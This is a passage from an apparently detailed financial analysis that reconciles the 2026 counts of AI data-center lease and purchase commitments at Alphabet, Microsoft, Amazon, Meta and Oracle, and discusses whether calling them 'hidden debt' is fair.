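| Shareholders' equity | About $244 billion | $43.1 billion |
| Yearly cash from operations | About $128 billion | $32.0 billion |
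| Commitments ÷ revenue | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Commitments ÷ equity | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Commitments ÷ cash from operations | 3.3 | 8.5 |

The Oracle figures are for the year to May 2026. Meta's revenue is its reported 2025 total, its annual cash from operations is double the amount for the first half of 2026, and its equity is inferred from Real Investment Advice's ratios.

The contrast is most striking in equity, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Oracle's equity is thin. Its goodwill, the premium it paid for companies it bought, is $62.3 billion, which exceeds its entire equity. If Oracle borrowed the full amount of its commitments, its debt would be more than nine times its equity. Real Investment Advice puts the ratio at over 10, slightly more than the May balance sheet supports if only borrowings are counted.

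But book equity exaggerates the difference between the two companies. Share buybacks and dividends reduce book equity, and Oracle has paid out so much that its equity was only $1.6 billion in May 2023. Investors valued the company far more highly, with the shares held by outsiders worth $347 billion in November 2025. Oracle could draw on that value by selling new shares, and Oracle (2026) announced that it sold $20 billion of them in the quarter to August 2026. The sale and that quarter's profit would together have raised book equity to roughly $65 billion.

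Cash flow is a better test, since Oracle has to pay its rent in cash. If its $260 billion of leases run for 15 to 19 years, the yearly rent once they have all started will be:

$260 billion ÷ 19 ≈ $13.7 billion, up to $260 billion ÷ 15 ≈ $17.3 billion

That is about half of Oracle's $32 billion in cash from operations in fiscal 2026. The same rent would take 11% to 14% of Meta's annual cash from operations. Oracle expects revenue from the new data centers to cover the rent, while Meta could pay it from its existing advertising business.

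Oracle also has no spare cash flow. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was –$23.7 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with –$0.4 billion the year before. The shortfall would have been larger if customers had not prepaid $4.6 billion, so far ahead of delivery that accounting rules treat the payments partly as loans. Oracle raised $54.4 billion during the year, most of it debt, and ended the year with $129.5 billion of borrowings. Meta, which has about three times Oracle's revenue, had $83.7 billion of long-term debt in June.

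Borrowing has become more expensive for Oracle, too. It paid 5.95% on 30-year bonds in September 2025 and 6.70% in February 2026, Cape Fear Advisors found. Part of that rise may reflect higher market rates rather than a larger premium for Oracle's risk, and the filing doesn't separate the two. Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, half of it from the share sale it has now completed, and said it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026.

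The leases will also change Oracle's balance sheet more than Meta's. At a discount rate of 6%, close to what Oracle pays on long-term bonds, a 17-year lease with equal yearly payments has a present value at handover of about 62% of the total rent:

$260 billion × 0.62 ≈ $160 billion

This liability would exceed Oracle's total borrowings in May. The company will never show exactly this amount, because the leases start over several years and it will be paying rent on the early ones before the last begin. It will also record assets of about the same size. But because the lease terms are so long, Oracle will have repaid little by 2029. Leases it has already signed could raise its total liabilities, which were $218.7 billion in May, by well over half.

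Oracle also faces a risk from its data center leases, which it warns investors typically don't match the length and pricing of its customer contracts. If a customer leaves after a few years, Oracle must keep paying the landlord and find another customer for the space, perhaps at a lower price. Meta uses its data centers itself, so it can't lose a customer in this way. But it also has no customer contractually bound to pay for them, whereas Oracle's backlog was more than twice its commitments.

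The gap between the two companies has narrowed since Nikkei's count. Oracle's cash from operations rose to $23 billion in the quarter to August, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and its free cash flow was –$5 billion. That quarter is a poor guide to the full year because customers were due to prepay large amounts during the year. Meta's free cash flow fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $784 million in the second. By September, Meta's commitments were four times its 2025 revenue, about the same multiple as Oracle's in May. But Meta had $90.3 billion of cash and securities at the end of June, compared with Oracle's $31.9 billion at the end of May.

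## Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon

Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon made up 58% of Nikkei's total in July. Alphabet's commitments were mostly purchases, while Microsoft's and Amazon's were more evenly split between purchases and leases.

| Company | Commitments in the July count | Share of the five-company total | Leases as a share of the company's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $420 billion | 25% | 43% |
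| Alphabet | About $408 billion | 25% | 19% |
| Microsoft | About $339 billion | 21% | 58% |
| Oracle | About $273 billion | 17% | 95% |
| Amazon | About $210 billion | 13% | 51% |
| All five | About $1,650 billion | 100% | 50% |

Leung's fiscal 2022 baseline of $206.3 billion covers all five companies. Meta had at least $22.4 billion of purchase commitments in September 2022. If it had about as much at the end of that year, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon together had at most $184 billion, and their $957 billion in the July count was at least five times as much.

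### Alphabet's jump in one quarter

Alphabet (2026) reported $811.0 billion of purchase and other commitments at the end of June, compared with $332.4 billion in the July count. The figure was $924.4 billion by the end of September, according to Sean.

| End of quarter | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase and other commitments | Of which multi-year agreements | Of which other orders | Due within a year |
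|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $75.6 billion | $332.4 billion | $232.7 billion | $99.7 billion | $138.0 billion |
| June 2026 | $85.2 billion | $811.0 billion | $707.0 billion | $104.0 billion | $200.7 billion |
| September 2026 | $130.5 billion | $924.4 billion | $802.1 billion | $122.3 billion | $213.4 billion |

Multi-year agreements account for $474.3 billion of the $478.6 billion increase between March and June. The other orders, mostly for goods that suppliers will deliver soon, barely changed.

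Most of the money in Alphabet's multi-year commitments is for long-term supply agreements, which reserve future production capacity for "technical infrastructure and inventory components". Technical infrastructure is the company's term for servers, network equipment and data centers. Morgan Stanley's researchers describe the purchases as chips, memory and networking gear, and Axios links them to the rapid growth of memory makers such as Micron.

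The inventory is for sale to customers. Google has begun supplying its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to other companies, so some of the components will go into machines it sells. If component prices collapsed, the inventory rule could require Alphabet to record a loss on those orders before delivery.

The total can jump in a single quarter because a supply agreement counts at full value once Alphabet signs it. In June, Alphabet expected these agreements to run generally through 2030. Spread over those four and a half years, the additional $474.3 billion comes to about $105 billion a year. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the second quarter was $44.9 billion.

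The timing fits at least one known deal, which Broadcom announced in April 2026. Under a long-term agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of Google's TPUs. It will also supply networking and other components for Google's next AI server racks until as late as 2031. Alphabet doesn't name the suppliers when it describes its supply agreements, so Broadcom's share of the $707.0 billion is unknown. The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026) links the total to Broadcom and to new chips from Marvell. But it reports that Google was still negotiating with Marvell, so that contract can't be part of the June total. PYMNTS's *Google Pushes Future Spending Commitments to $811 Billion* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, attributes the jump more generally to securing resources for AI infrastructure.

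The increase had begun a quarter earlier. Alphabet's note for the end of 2025 listed only $7.7 billion of content licenses under commitments, and the same note three months later listed $232.7 billion, mainly for supply agreements. Morgan Stanley compares the $707.0 billion in June with $72.5 billion in 2025. The $72.5 billion must come from another source, probably the wider measure that includes open orders. If so, the comparable figure for June is $811.0 billion, and the increase was about elevenfold rather than tenfold.

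Growth from June to September is harder to interpret because Alphabet may have changed its method. In June, the company counted only minimum quantities and prices for agreements with variable terms. Sean found that the figure in the September note was based on the maximum contractual limits where price or volume could vary. Some of the $95.1 billion increase in multi-year agreements could therefore come from counting the same contracts differently. The September figure also includes $4.5 billion of standby letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay suppliers if Alphabet does not.

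### When Alphabet has to pay

At the end of September, Alphabet had $213.4 billion of purchase commitments due within a year. Its third-quarter capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, or about $206 billion at an annual rate. As with Meta, much of the near-term commitment must already be part of the company's published spending plans.

The other $711.0 billion falls due after September 2027. Alphabet expects to make the significant majority of its supply payments by the end of 2031. If it paid the whole $711.0 billion by then, the average would be:

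$711.0 billion ÷ 4.25 years ≈ $167 billion a year

The true average is lower, because some energy contracts run until 2054 and the total now includes maximum amounts that Alphabet may not have to buy. But the agreements commit the company to spending at a large fraction of its current rate for several more years. They are also less flexible than a spending plan, which management can cut if demand for AI is weaker than expected.

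Energy contracts are a small part of the total, but they are unusually long, running for between three and 26 years. They generally have take-or-pay terms, with substantial fees for ending them early. Alphabet would still have to pay for some of the power even if it stopped buying servers in 2031.

Alphabet raised money in the same quarter as the jump. In June, it sold $20.5 billion of shares to the public, another $10.0 billion to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway, and $19.0 billion of preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares. Alphabet said the proceeds of the public offerings could pay for AI infrastructure, among other things. At the end of June, it had $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities.

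Those reserves are large, but Alphabet's commitments have grown faster than its business. The company generated $84.9 billion of cash from operations in the first half of 2026, or about $170 billion at an annual rate. Its commitments were 2.4 times that amount in the July count and 6.2 times by September, about the same as Meta's ratio.

### Alphabet's $1.08 trillion and the equity derivatives

Some press reports give a higher September total than the two categories in Nikkei's count support. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, puts Alphabet's commitments at $1.08 trillion. Purchases and leases not yet commenced add up to slightly less:

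$924.4 billion + $130.5 billion = $1,054.9 billion

The difference of about $25 billion may be rent on leases that have already started. Those payments came to $24.3 billion at the end of June, before discounting, and adding them gives almost exactly $1.08 trillion. A promise to provide $24.1 billion of further guarantees, also in the June filing, would also fit. The difference can't be the full $98.5 billion of guarantees that Alphabet has already given for other companies' data centers and power equipment, since including them would bring the total to $1.15 trillion. Under either explanation, the figure to compare with July's $408 billion is $1.055 trillion.

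The July figure also excluded the $30 billion of equity derivatives that Real Investment Advice mentioned. Alphabet had promised the money to a private company if it met operational and financial milestones by 2030. By June, the outstanding conditional funding had fallen to $20.0 billion.

Alphabet also signed a short-term lease in June for $5.8 billion, starting in the third quarter. That is more than three times what it paid on all its operating leases in the first half of the year. Alphabet may never record a lease liability for it, because tenants don't have to record leases of twelve months or less, even after they start. The filing lists the $5.8 billion separately from the $85.2 billion of longer leases, so a count based only on the main lease figure would miss it.

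### Microsoft's leases and its older purchase figures

Microsoft's leases grew faster than Alphabet's from a larger base. Microsoft (2025) reported $92.7 billion of leases not yet commenced in June 2025, primarily for data centers. The total rose to $196.6 billion in March 2026, which is the figure in the July count, and to $329.1 billion in June 2026. The increase in the final quarter of that fiscal year was $132.5 billion, more than the total in June 2025.

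The leases run for up to 20 years, as they did in 2025, but the last ones are now expected to start later. In June 2025, Microsoft expected the final leases to begin by fiscal 2031. A year later, it expected them to begin by fiscal 2033, and Sean gives fiscal 2034 as the date in the September filing. If every lease in the June 2026 total ran for the full 20 years, the rent would average about $16.5 billion a year once all had started. Shorter leases would mean higher annual payments over fewer years.

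BTW Media points out that some of that rent still depends on contractual conditions, and Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of the $329.1 billion is conditional. It also doesn't disclose the landlords, the sites or the amount of rent starting each year.

The purchase portion of Microsoft's July figure still dated from June 2025 and consisted of roughly $110 billion of purchase commitments and $32 billion of construction commitments. Microsoft ranked third in the count, but that portion needed to grow by only $82 billion, or 58%, for Microsoft to overtake Meta. Its leases more than doubled in the nine months to March. Microsoft may well have had the largest commitments of the five when the article appeared.

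The September filing doesn't settle this, because it gives no total for Microsoft's purchase commitments. Sean found only a warning that the company may have to sign long-term commitments to obtain scarce supplies. Microsoft evidently faces the same shortages that led Alphabet to sign its supply agreements.

Microsoft's lease total was roughly $393 billion in September, if Oracle still had about $260 billion of the combined $653 billion in the two companies' latest filings.

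The annual report is more useful for payment dates. MBI Deep Dives puts Microsoft's total commitments at about $502 billion in June 2026, with about 68% due after fiscal 2027. That leaves around $161 billion due in the twelve months to June 2027. Subtracting the $329.1 billion of leases from the $502 billion would not give a reliable figure for purchases, because tables of this kind usually include debt and leases that have already started, and don't always include every lease that hasn't.

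Microsoft's leases also complicate comparisons with its spending plans. The company changed an accounting estimate so that it will classify more of its future data center leases as operating leases and fewer as finance leases, which resemble purchases on credit. The change will reduce its reported capital expenditure for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, BTW Media reports, although management's underlying investment plan has not changed.

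### Amazon's commitments by year

Amazon had the smallest commitments in the July count, with $106.4 billion of leases and $103.8 billion of purchases. Those figures came from its March filing. Six months later, its total had doubled to about $419 billion, almost exactly Meta's total in the July count.

Amazon now reports its purchase commitments on two lines. Sean found that at the end of September the company had committed $159.6 billion to property and equipment and $94.8 billion to energy, digital content and software. Amazon's note for the end of 2025 combined the two in one line, so the comparable September figure is their sum, $254.4 billion. On that basis, purchase commitments rose 145% in six months. Commitments for leases that had not yet begun rose 55%, to $164.9 billion.

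The new breakdown implies that Amazon's commitments for property and equipment grew by more than $55.8 billion. That would be the increase if the entire $103.8 billion in March had been for property and equipment, but the March figure also included energy, content and software. Property and equipment is still a broad category, since Amazon runs warehouses and delivery aircraft as well as data centers.

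Amazon is the only one of the five that shows its commitments for each of the next several years. The schedule for property and equipment is the most informative part:

| Payment due | Property and equipment not yet delivered | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2026 | $14.0 billion | 9% |
| 2027 | $63.9 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $25.2 billion | 16% |
| 2029 | $25.4 billion | 16% |
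| 2030 | $28.9 billion | 18% |
| After 2030 | $2.2 billion | 1% |
| Total | $159.6 billion | 100% |

Almost half of the money is due by the end of 2027. Amazon has not yet placed most of its orders for 2028, so the drop that year doesn't mean that it plans to spend less. Payments are nearly constant from 2028 to 2030 and then almost stop, which suggests that Amazon too has signed long-term supply agreements that end around 2030.

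Amazon's lease payments fall due much later than its payments for property and equipment. At the end of 2025, 64% of the lease payments were due after 2030, compared with 1% of the property and equipment payments as of September. A dollar of purchases therefore affects Amazon's cash much sooner than a dollar of leases, although Nikkei's total counts them equally.

MBI Deep Dives uses Amazon's schedule to argue that the commitments are less alarming than their total. Its figure of about $650 billion for June is wider than Nikkei's, since Amazon's full table also covers debt and leases that have already started. About 60% of it falls due after 2030. The other 40% works out at roughly:

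$260 billion ÷ 4.5 years ≈ $58 billion a year

That is a fair way to judge the size of a long contract, but it gives only a minimum for each year. Amazon will add to the payments for 2028 and 2029 as it signs more contracts, just as it added to the total between March and September.

The newsletter's guess that the other companies' payments follow a similar pattern does not fit Alphabet. Purchases make up 88% of Alphabet's September total, and most of those payments are due by the end of 2031. Amazon's leases push a much larger part of its commitments into later years. The companies also count variable contracts differently, which widens the difference between their figures. Amazon includes only minimum quantities and prices, or the penalty for ending the contract, while Alphabet's multi-year figure now includes maximum amounts. Alphabet's $924.4 billion of purchases was 3.6 times Amazon's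 $254.4 billion in September, but the gap in what the two companies must pay is probably smaller.

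## Other counts of the same commitments, from $662 billion to more than $3 trillion

Nikkei Asia's estimate was one of several counts in 2026. In February, Moody's found $662 billion of commitments at the same five companies, and at the end of October the news agency Bloomberg found more than $3 trillion. The highest figure, over $3.5 trillion, comes from MacroMicro, an economic research site. The counts overlap heavily because they all draw on company filings. They differ because they use company accounts from different dates, cover between four and nine companies, and don't all include the same contracts.

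| Count | Published in 2026 | Companies | Leases not yet commenced | Purchases and other orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | $662 billion | Left out | $662 billion |
| Nikkei | 21 July | Same five | $821 billion | $829 billion | $1.65 trillion |
| Bloomberg | 30 July | Four, without Oracle | Included, no subtotal | Included, no subtotal | About $2.4 trillion |
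| Wall Street Journal | Mid-August | The five plus Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX | $1.2 trillion | $1.9 trillion | About $3 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | 25 August | The five plus Nvidia and Broadcom | $1.1 trillion | $1.7 trillion | Over $3.1 trillion, with guarantees |
| MacroMicro | About September | "Big Tech" | Included, no subtotal | Included, no subtotal | Over $3.5 trillion, with guarantees and equity stakes |
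| Bloomberg | 30 October | Same five as Nikkei | $1.3 trillion | $1.9 trillion | Over $3 trillion |

### Counts of leases alone

Leases are the easiest category to compare, because the accounting rules define when a lease commences. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Moody's $662 billion was part of $969 billion in undiscounted lease payments that the five companies had promised by the end of 2025. The article says the whole $969 billion is for data centers "that have yet to be built", but the other $307 billion must be rent on leases that had already started.

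Moody's also put the $662 billion at 113% of the companies' adjusted debt, which implies:

$662 billion ÷ 1.13 ≈ $586 billion

Leung found only $430 billion of borrowings a few months later. Rating agencies usually add other obligations, such as leases that have started, to a company's bonds and loans. Moody's therefore had a better basis for comparison than Nikkei's $1.35 trillion of total liabilities, although the $662 billion includes future interest.

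Morgan Stanley reached almost the same lease figure as Moody's $662 billion, using filings of about the same date. *AI资本局*, a Chinese summary of the bank's research, gives $675 billion for the five companies: $261 billion at Oracle, $155 billion at Microsoft, $104 billion at Meta, $96 billion at Amazon and $59 billion at Alphabet. The $13 billion difference almost certainly comes from Oracle, whose leases stood at $248 billion in November 2025. Replacing Morgan Stanley's $261 billion with that figure gives exactly Moody's total.

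By late July, Moody's had a much larger total of $1.2 trillion, which Ma reported alongside Nikkei's. More than $820 billion of it was for data centers still under construction, close to the $821.4 billion of leases in the rebuilt Nikkei count. The remaining $380 billion or so is probably rent on leases that had started, as in the February report. If so, Moody's and Nikkei agreed about the leases, and Moody's total was lower only because it left out purchases.

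Goldman Sachs found about $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, up from an estimate of $750 billion a month earlier, according to 鲍 in *天量资本开支的“来源”*. The article adds $982 billion of purchase commitments, which Morgan Stanley's credit analysts had counted at the five companies and Nvidia, for a total of nearly $2 trillion. But the purchase figure is from the end of March, before Alphabet's purchase commitments alone jumped to $811.0 billion.

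Together, these counts give a consistent series for the five companies:

| Approximate date of the filings | Leases not yet commenced | Count |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $240 billion | Morgan Stanley |
| End of 2025 | $662 billion | Moody's |
| March 2026 | $821 billion | Leung |
| June 2026 | $1,100 billion | Morgan Stanley |
| September 2026 | $1,304 billion | Sean |

Lease commitments nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2026. Wider scope can't explain the increase, because the figures cover the same companies and the same category of commitment.

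### Reconciling the larger totals

Bloomberg published its first count nine days after Nikkei's article. It covered one company fewer, yet its total was $750 billion higher. 钛媒体's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元* gives $902 billion for Alphabet and nearly $700 billion for Meta, and the June filings account for both:

Alphabet: $811.0 billion of purchases + $85.2 billion of leases + $5.8 billion for a short-term lease = $902.0 billion

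Meta: $349.3 billion of purchases + $279.0 billion of leases + $68 billion of leases signed in July ≈ $696 billion

Bloomberg used the same two categories as Nikkei, with slightly more complete lease figures. Its total for the four companies was about $1 trillion higher than Nikkei's $1,377 billion, mostly because Nikkei had published just before a round of new filings. The extra leases account for only $74 billion of the increase.

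Most of the commitments in Alphabet's June filing are supply agreements, which are orders the company placed itself. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gives a misleading explanation of Alphabet's share when it describes much of the growth as "structured through off-balance-sheet vehicles".

Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant separately counted more than $2.5 trillion of leases and purchases at "the main hyperscalers" that week, in a column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. Bryant's figure probably includes Oracle, since adding Oracle's $273 billion to the $2.4 trillion gives about $2.7 trillion.

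The Wall Street Journal's analysis followed in mid-August. FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet* credits it to Peter Rudegeair and Peter Santilli. It covered Nikkei's five companies plus the chip makers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD and the rocket company SpaceX. The total was about $3.1 trillion, with $1.2 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in purchases. According to MacroMicro, $2.4 trillion of that belonged to the four largest cloud companies, which matches Bloomberg's July figure. Oracle accounts for nearly $0.3 trillion more, and the four added companies account for the other $0.4 trillion or so.

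Some reports therefore overstated how fast the commitments were growing. 董 writes in *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍* that they had grown by about 50% in two months, from $1.8 trillion to $3 trillion. Those figures imply a rise of two-thirds, and the article doesn't list the companies included in the earlier total.

Sources also disagree about the leases in the Journal's analysis. Two Chinese summaries give $1.2 trillion, but the accounting writer Olga Usvyatsky, whom MBI Deep Dives quotes, refers to "the $904 billion of the off the balance sheet leases". Both figures are probably right, for different groups of companies. The Journal put Meta's leases at $347 billion, including those signed in July. With Alphabet's $85.2 billion and Microsoft's $329.1 billion, that makes $761 billion and leaves:

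$904 billion − $761 billion = $143 billion

This is a plausible figure for Amazon, whose leases stood at $106.4 billion in March and $164.9 billion in September. It is too small to also include Oracle's roughly $260 billion. Adding Oracle to the $904 billion gives about $1.16 trillion, which rounds to $1.2 trillion. So the $904 billion covers the four largest cloud companies, and the $1.2 trillion covers all nine. Usvyatsky was discussing a graphic in the article that probably showed only those four.

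Morgan Stanley's lease figure was $1.1 trillion, slightly lower than the Journal's. The July leases explain this difference as well, since without them the five companies' leases came to about $1,096 billion at the end of June.

The leases and purchases Morgan Stanley counted add up to $2.8 trillion, while 金融界's *摩根士丹利研报，七家科技巨头，AI表外承诺超3.1万亿美元* (2026) puts the bank's total at more than $3.1 trillion. That article carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, but Axios also reported roughly $3 trillion for the same seven companies. The remaining $0.3 trillion is probably mostly guarantees, which the Chinese article lists among the commitments.

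Alphabet's entry supports this reading. Morgan Stanley attributed $890 billion to the company but used the narrower figure of $707.0 billion for Alphabet's purchases. Adding leases brings that to $792 billion, about $98 billion short of the total. Guarantees and similar conditional promises would explain most of the gap. Alphabet had roughly $75 billion of them in June, judging by the September figure and quarterly increase in 信報's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*.

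MacroMicro used the widest definition of all. About 85% of its $3.5 trillion is leases and purchases. The rest is equity investments in AI start-ups, SPVs and residual value guarantees (promises to compensate investors if a leased building loses value). On Nikkei's two categories, its total would be:

$3.5 trillion × 0.85 ≈ $3.0 trillion

That is slightly less than the Journal's figure. Counts based on the June filings therefore agree much more closely than their headlines suggest.

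### Why the companies' figures don't add cleanly

All these totals add together purchase commitments that the companies measure by different rules. Sean concludes that the figures from Alphabet, Meta and Amazon "do not add".

| Company | What its purchase figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Multi-year agreements, at the maximum where price or volume can vary, plus open orders | Power contracts without a fixed or minimum commitment |
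| Meta | Non-cancelable contracts, at the minimum where amounts can vary | Cloud capacity it may have to buy; clean-energy contracts without a fixed volume |
| Amazon | Property, equipment, energy, content and software, at the minimum where amounts can vary | Open orders for normal operations that it can generally cancel |
| Microsoft | Purchase and construction commitments, in its annual report | Changes since the last annual report |

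For example, a company might agree to buy between one million and two million chips at $10,000 each. It would report a $20 billion commitment under the rule Alphabet used in September, but $10 billion under Meta's or Amazon's rule. Amazon also counts only the minimum if a regulator still has to approve the contract. Alphabet's open orders may widen the gap, because Amazon's rule could exclude some of them.

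Oracle's figure is uncertain for a different reason. The rebuilt Nikkei count leaves only about $13 billion for Oracle's purchases, but Bryant found $19 billion of unconditional commitments for "cloud infrastructure assets" in Oracle's annual report. Nikkei may have missed part of that amount or classified it differently. The difference is too small to change the five-company total much.

The lease figures are more uniform, but they omit variable payments, such as charges for power and maintenance, which don't count toward the lease liability. According to *AI资本局*, Morgan Stanley found that these payments made up 30% of Alphabet's total lease costs, about 25% of Meta's and more than 10% of Amazon's. The bank expected those shares to rise as new data center leases begin.

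Adding companies together can also count the same spending twice. Broadcom supplies Google's AI chips and orders components and manufacturing from its own suppliers. The Journal and Morgan Stanley count both companies' purchase commitments, so the cost of making one chip can appear twice. Nikkei's narrower group avoids that overlap but may contain others. Much of Meta's purchase total is for outside cloud capacity. If another of the five companies provides it, Nikkei's total also includes that company's orders for the necessary servers.

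### The same five companies since July

Following Nikkei's five companies and two categories separates real growth from wider scope. Leung took the first step soon after Nikkei's article, replacing Alphabet's March figures with those for June and leaving the other companies unchanged:

$1,650.7 billion − $408.0 billion + $896.2 billion ≈ $2,139 billion

Leung's updated total of $2.14 trillion was incomplete because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had not yet released their June filings.

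Bloomberg's October count is the closest to Nikkei's in scope. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the total at about $3.2 trillion, with $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. According to 凤凰网, the count excludes existing leases and debt and uses each company's latest filing, except for Microsoft's purchase and construction orders, whose figures date from June. Three weeks later, Sean calculated a lease total of $1.304 trillion, which agrees with Bloomberg's.

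| Company | July count | Latest filings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $408 billion | $1,055 billion | $647 billion |
| Meta | $421 billion | $810 billion | $390 billion |
| Amazon | $210 billion | $419 billion | $209 billion |
| Microsoft and Oracle | $612 billion | About $920 billion | About $310 billion |
| All five | $1,651 billion | About $3,200 billion | About $1,550 billion |

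The total almost doubled, and Alphabet accounts for about 42% of the increase. The two articles appeared just over three months apart, but most of the filings they draw on are six months apart.

The row for Microsoft and Oracle is an estimate. Their leases come to $653 billion. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had $1,633 billion of purchase commitments in September, which leaves about $267 billion of Bloomberg's $1.9 trillion for Microsoft and Oracle. Oracle's share is small, so Microsoft had roughly $250 billion of purchase and construction commitments in June 2026. That estimate could be off by about $50 billion because Bloomberg's figure is rounded, but it is still well above the June 2025 figure of $142.1 billion used in the July count. The July count was therefore probably too low.

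Some of the $1.55 trillion increase is therefore not recent growth. Microsoft's purchase commitments rose by about $110 billion over a full year, and part of that rise came before March. Alphabet's switch to maximum contract amounts could account for as much as $95 billion. Excluding both amounts, the latest total would be about $3.0 trillion, still around 80% more than in July.

Alphabet's open orders make little difference to the growth rate. Without them, the July count would have been $1.55 trillion and the latest total about $3.08 trillion, still almost twice as much.

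Comparing the headline totals understates this growth. The Journal reported about $3 trillion in August and Bloomberg more than $3 trillion in October, but the Journal's total included four more companies. Nikkei's five had about $2.7 trillion of commitments on Bloomberg's July figures, so their total rose by roughly $0.5 trillion in a quarter.

Long contracts for memory chips probably explain part of the growth in purchases. Memory is scarce, and Bryant writes that suppliers now insist on multiyear commitments to protect themselves against a downturn in AI. Micron has signed roughly five-year agreements covering at least $100 billion of future revenue. By April, the storage maker Sandisk had at least $42 billion of commitments from three customers. Samsung has indicated it might reserve up to 70% of its capacity for customers with long-term contracts.

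These suppliers usually require deposits or financial guarantees. Bryant sees a possible sign of such deals at Meta, where cash set aside under infrastructure purchase agreements rose from $5 billion in March to almost $11 billion in June. The restrictions on that cash end between 2028 and 2030. But Meta doesn't say what it is buying under those agreements, and Alphabet declined to tell Bryant whether its commitments included memory.

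The companies have more freedom in buying AI processors, which are usually the most expensive equipment in a data center. Bryant reports that they try not to order too many of Nvidia's chips in advance. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company could slow such purchases if demand weakened. AI processors may therefore make up a smaller share of the commitments than of what the companies eventually spend.

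## Whether "hidden debt" is the right name

The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Morgan Stanley mostly called these contracts commitments. Nikkei's phrase "hidden debt" spread further, and the first detailed objection to it appeared within two days.

### From "hidden" to "hiding"

Yamada used "hidden" to mean that the commitments are in the notes instead of on the balance sheet. Many headline writers wrote that the companies "are hiding" them, which implies intent. The headline of The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* continued "using the trick that toppled Enron". TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) came out the day after Nikkei's article, and TechRadar's *Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Oracle 'are hiding an estimated $1.65 trillion'* followed a week later. The technology critic Ed Zitron called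 the total "a corporate scandal", according to Benzinga's *Big Tech's Off-Balance-Sheet AI Debt Reportedly Tops $1.65 Trillion* (2026). In August, *Alphabet, Meta, and Microsoft Are Hiding $3 Trillion in Debt* (Duprey, 2026) used the same verb for the larger count.

The articles were often more careful than their headlines. The Next Web called the practice perfectly legal. TechSpot called the debt "technically disclosed" under its headline but an "undisclosed sum" in its first paragraph.

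The "trick" in The Next Web's headline comes from a different story. *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron* (Iacone, 2026), published by Bloomberg Law, describes financing vehicles that resemble Enron's and can mask how much debt a company is taking on. The Next Web combined that story with Nikkei's count and placed the $1.65 trillion inside such vehicles. TechRadar made the same connection. But Nikkei's total excludes the vehicles' debt, whether or not the comparison with Enron is fair.

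Leung objected to both words in Nikkei's phrase "hidden debt" because the companies had published the figures and most of the total was not debt. Leung's own label, "disclosed but unrecognized future commitments", is accurate. The accounting writer Olga Usvyatsky and the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives made similar points a few weeks later, in response to the Wall Street Journal's $3 trillion count. Usvyatsky noted that keeping a commitment off the balance sheet does not break accounting rules, and that the Journal had found its numbers in the companies' own filings. She still thought that commitments of this size could cause problems if AI falls short of expectations.

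The newsletter MBI Deep Dives told investors they need not worry unless the returns on AI were spectacularly bad, but said this view might change if the commitments kept growing. Its writer owns shares and warns readers that this could bias the analysis.

### Disclosed, but hard to use

Leung is right that the companies did not conceal the totals. Their filings are free to read, Nikkei itself called the practice legitimate, and Moody's had counted the leases five months earlier. The Moody's analyst David Gonzales described the leases as "yet to be on the balance sheet", according to Fortune's *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data-center buildout*. That phrase is more exact than "hidden" because it describes a delay.

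A computer can find many of the figures in seconds because companies file their accounts with machine-readable labels, in a format called XBRL. *Off-Balance Sheet Liabilities* (2025), by the data vendor Calcbench, used a single label to search the S&P 500 for unrecorded purchase obligations going back to the start of 2024.

But someone reading the accounts normally could easily miss them. Calcbench's *Analyzing Oracle's AI Exposure* (2025) found $99.8 billion of Oracle's lease commitments at the bottom of a note headed "Leases". Oracle's balance sheet showed operating lease liabilities of $11.5 billion, so an investor who read only the balance sheet would have missed almost nine-tenths of the combined amount.

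The XBRL labels don't fully solve the problem either, because they cover the accounts and notes but not the management commentary. A search of the labels for March would have found the $232.7 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's notes but missed the $332.4 billion in its commentary. MBI Deep Dives points out that Alphabet does not reconcile the two figures. The disclosures were easier to compare before the SEC stopped requiring a standard table of contractual obligations. Amazon kept a full table, Microsoft kept part of one, and Alphabet and Meta switched to prose.

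The disclosures are hard enough to use that even an article about them got two totals wrong. In an opinion piece for The Wire, the technology entrepreneur Pravin Kaushal argued that the companies disclose their obligations, but not where most investors look. He estimated three of the five totals instead of taking them from filings. His figure for Alphabet was about $250 billion, 39% below the $408 billion in its filings. His figure for Amazon was about $350 billion, 67% above the $210 billion in its filings.

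The companies keep some important information private. Investors could learn in March that Meta had $147.8 billion of purchase payments due after 2027, but not which years they were due, which suppliers they would go to, or what Meta would have to pay to cancel. "Hidden" describes those terms better than it describes the totals. Investors would also need the terms to decide how much of the total should be called debt.

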